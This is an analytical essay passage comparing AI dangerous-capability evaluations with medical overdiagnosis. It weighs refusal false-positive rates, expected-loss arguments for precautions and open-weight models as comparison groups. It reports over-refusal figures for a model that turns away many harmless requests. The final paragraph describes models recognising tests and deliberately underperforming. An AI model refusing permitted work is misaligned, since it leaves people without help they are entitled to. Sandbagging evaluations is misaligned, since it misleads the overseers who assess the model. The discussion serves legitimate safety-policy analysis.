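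The positive predictive value of a refusal can be very low, because few users want to cause harm. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight model Beam (one that anyone can download and modify) refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and these rates held in ordinary use, Beam would turn away about 208 harmless requests for each harmful one. Test sets usually contain more borderline requests than ordinary use does, so the real ratio may be lower.

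If a developer announces a dangerous capability with every release and no harm follows, people may also start to ignore the announcements. Ignoring them would be reasonable if the capabilities were harmless, but a serious mistake if safeguards had prevented the harm.

### Precautions against a catastrophe

Missing a dangerous capability can be much worse than flagging a harmless one. A missed cancer harms one patient, whereas every user of a model may gain access to a dangerous capability that evaluators missed. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot withdraw it after release.

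The case for accepting many unneeded precautions depends on the size of the possible loss. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and subject experts about the 2025 trial. They also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined a new trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group.

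If AI added 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk of an outbreak costing $1 trillion, it would add $4 billion a year to the expected loss. Safeguards that removed half of the added risk would be worth up to $2 billion a year, even though the extra outbreak would occur in only one year in 250. A developer could therefore be right to take precautions that nearly always turn out to be unnecessary.

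The first objection is that these numbers are highly uncertain. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If the added risk varied in proportion, the expected loss would be anywhere from about $67 million to $13 billion a year. This method can also justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the catastrophe, if the assumed damage is large enough.

Precautions may also protect nobody. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one model does little good, even if the attack would be terrible. Reflection AI tried to measure how much risk Beam added by comparing it with Kimi K3, another open-weight model, in a small planning trial. The difference was not significant, but the trial was too small to show that the two models are equally dangerous. Safeguards can also fail. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants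 reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite safeguards.

Restrictions can also lead to deaths, because biologists use the same models to study diseases and develop treatments. A fair calculation must include those deaths, which may be numerous even if they are less visible than deaths from an attack.

The case for a precaution therefore depends on its downsides and whether it would work. METR separates when to start developing safeguards from when to apply them. It recommends developing them before a trial shows an urgent need, partly because developers can use the extra time to reduce wrongful refusals. Weak evidence can justify this preparation, but blocking a whole field of legitimate research should require better evidence that the restriction would prevent harm.

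### What does the absence of harm prove?

If a developer adds safeguards every time an evaluation flags a capability, the absence of attacks doesn't show whether the safeguards prevented them or nobody could have carried one out anyway. Doctors face the same difficulty when they treat a cancer found by screening, because it might never have harmed the patient even if left untreated.

Medical researchers can estimate overdiagnosis by comparing screened and unscreened groups, but AI researchers cannot observe what would happen if developers released the same models without safeguards.

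Waiting for a catastrophe would not settle the question either. If an unprotected capability added 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk, 99.6% of years would pass without the extra outbreak. It would take about 173 such years to halve the odds that the capability was dangerous. Researchers would have to count something more common, such as attempts to obtain materials or serious accidents. If the authorities usually detected 20 attempts a year, researchers would probably notice a doubling within a year.

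### Could open-weight models serve as a comparison group?

Open-weight models may offer a partial substitute for an unscreened group. Suppose evaluators flag a capability in a closed model, its developer adds safeguards, and an open-weight model reaches the same level a year later. Users can remove the open model's safeguards. If attempted misuse and accidents do not increase, the capability was probably less dangerous at that level than the evaluators feared. This approach is inferred from the medical design, and no published study appears to have made the comparison.

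One of the comparison's weaknesses is that the open model would arrive later, when defences may have improved, perhaps because the first flag gave governments and suppliers time to prepare. An early warning that worked could then look like a false alarm. Japanese researchers had a similar problem because better treatment of neuroblastoma could have hidden the effect of ending screening.

Closed and open models also share the same users. An attacker could use either or both, so the groups would overlap even more than in the PLCO prostate trial, where many men in the comparison group had PSA tests anyway.

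Equal test scores may not mean equal capability, especially if one developer trained its model on similar questions. Some users of the open model would leave its safeguards in place. Attempts to misuse the open model may be harder to count, because a developer can monitor conversations on its own service but not on other people's computers. Harm could also take years to appear, so a short follow-up could make a dangerous capability look harmless.

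These weaknesses make a rise in harm more informative than a lack of one. If attempts increased soon after the open model appeared, and people had used the model in them, the original flag would look justified. If attempts didn't increase, overdiagnosis would be only one possible explanation. The comparison also doesn't justify publishing a dangerous model, because researchers would see the result only after exposing everyone to the risk.

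Randomised trials with novices are safer and avoid most of these problems, because both groups work at the same time under supervision. But they can test only one barrier, the users' lack of skill, and cannot show how many people would attempt an attack or whether existing defences would stop them.

### Two differences from medicine

A capability that is harmless when a model is released can become dangerous without any change to the model, because the people who use it and the tools they combine it with can change within months. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have used a photograph to spot a mistake. Outside programmers may also need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A tumour's danger also depends on the patient, but a patient's life expectancy seldom changes as quickly as a model's users and tools. Anyone who judges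 a capability harmless should state which users and tools the judgement covers and when someone will check it again.

Unlike tumours, AI models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, as Bengio and colleagues warned. If a model deliberately performs worse, evaluators may miss a real capability. It may also behave badly in an artificial scenario in a way it never would in ordinary use, leading evaluators to flag a danger that does not exist. Removing the safeguards from an open copy would not correct either error, because the copy might also behave differently under test.
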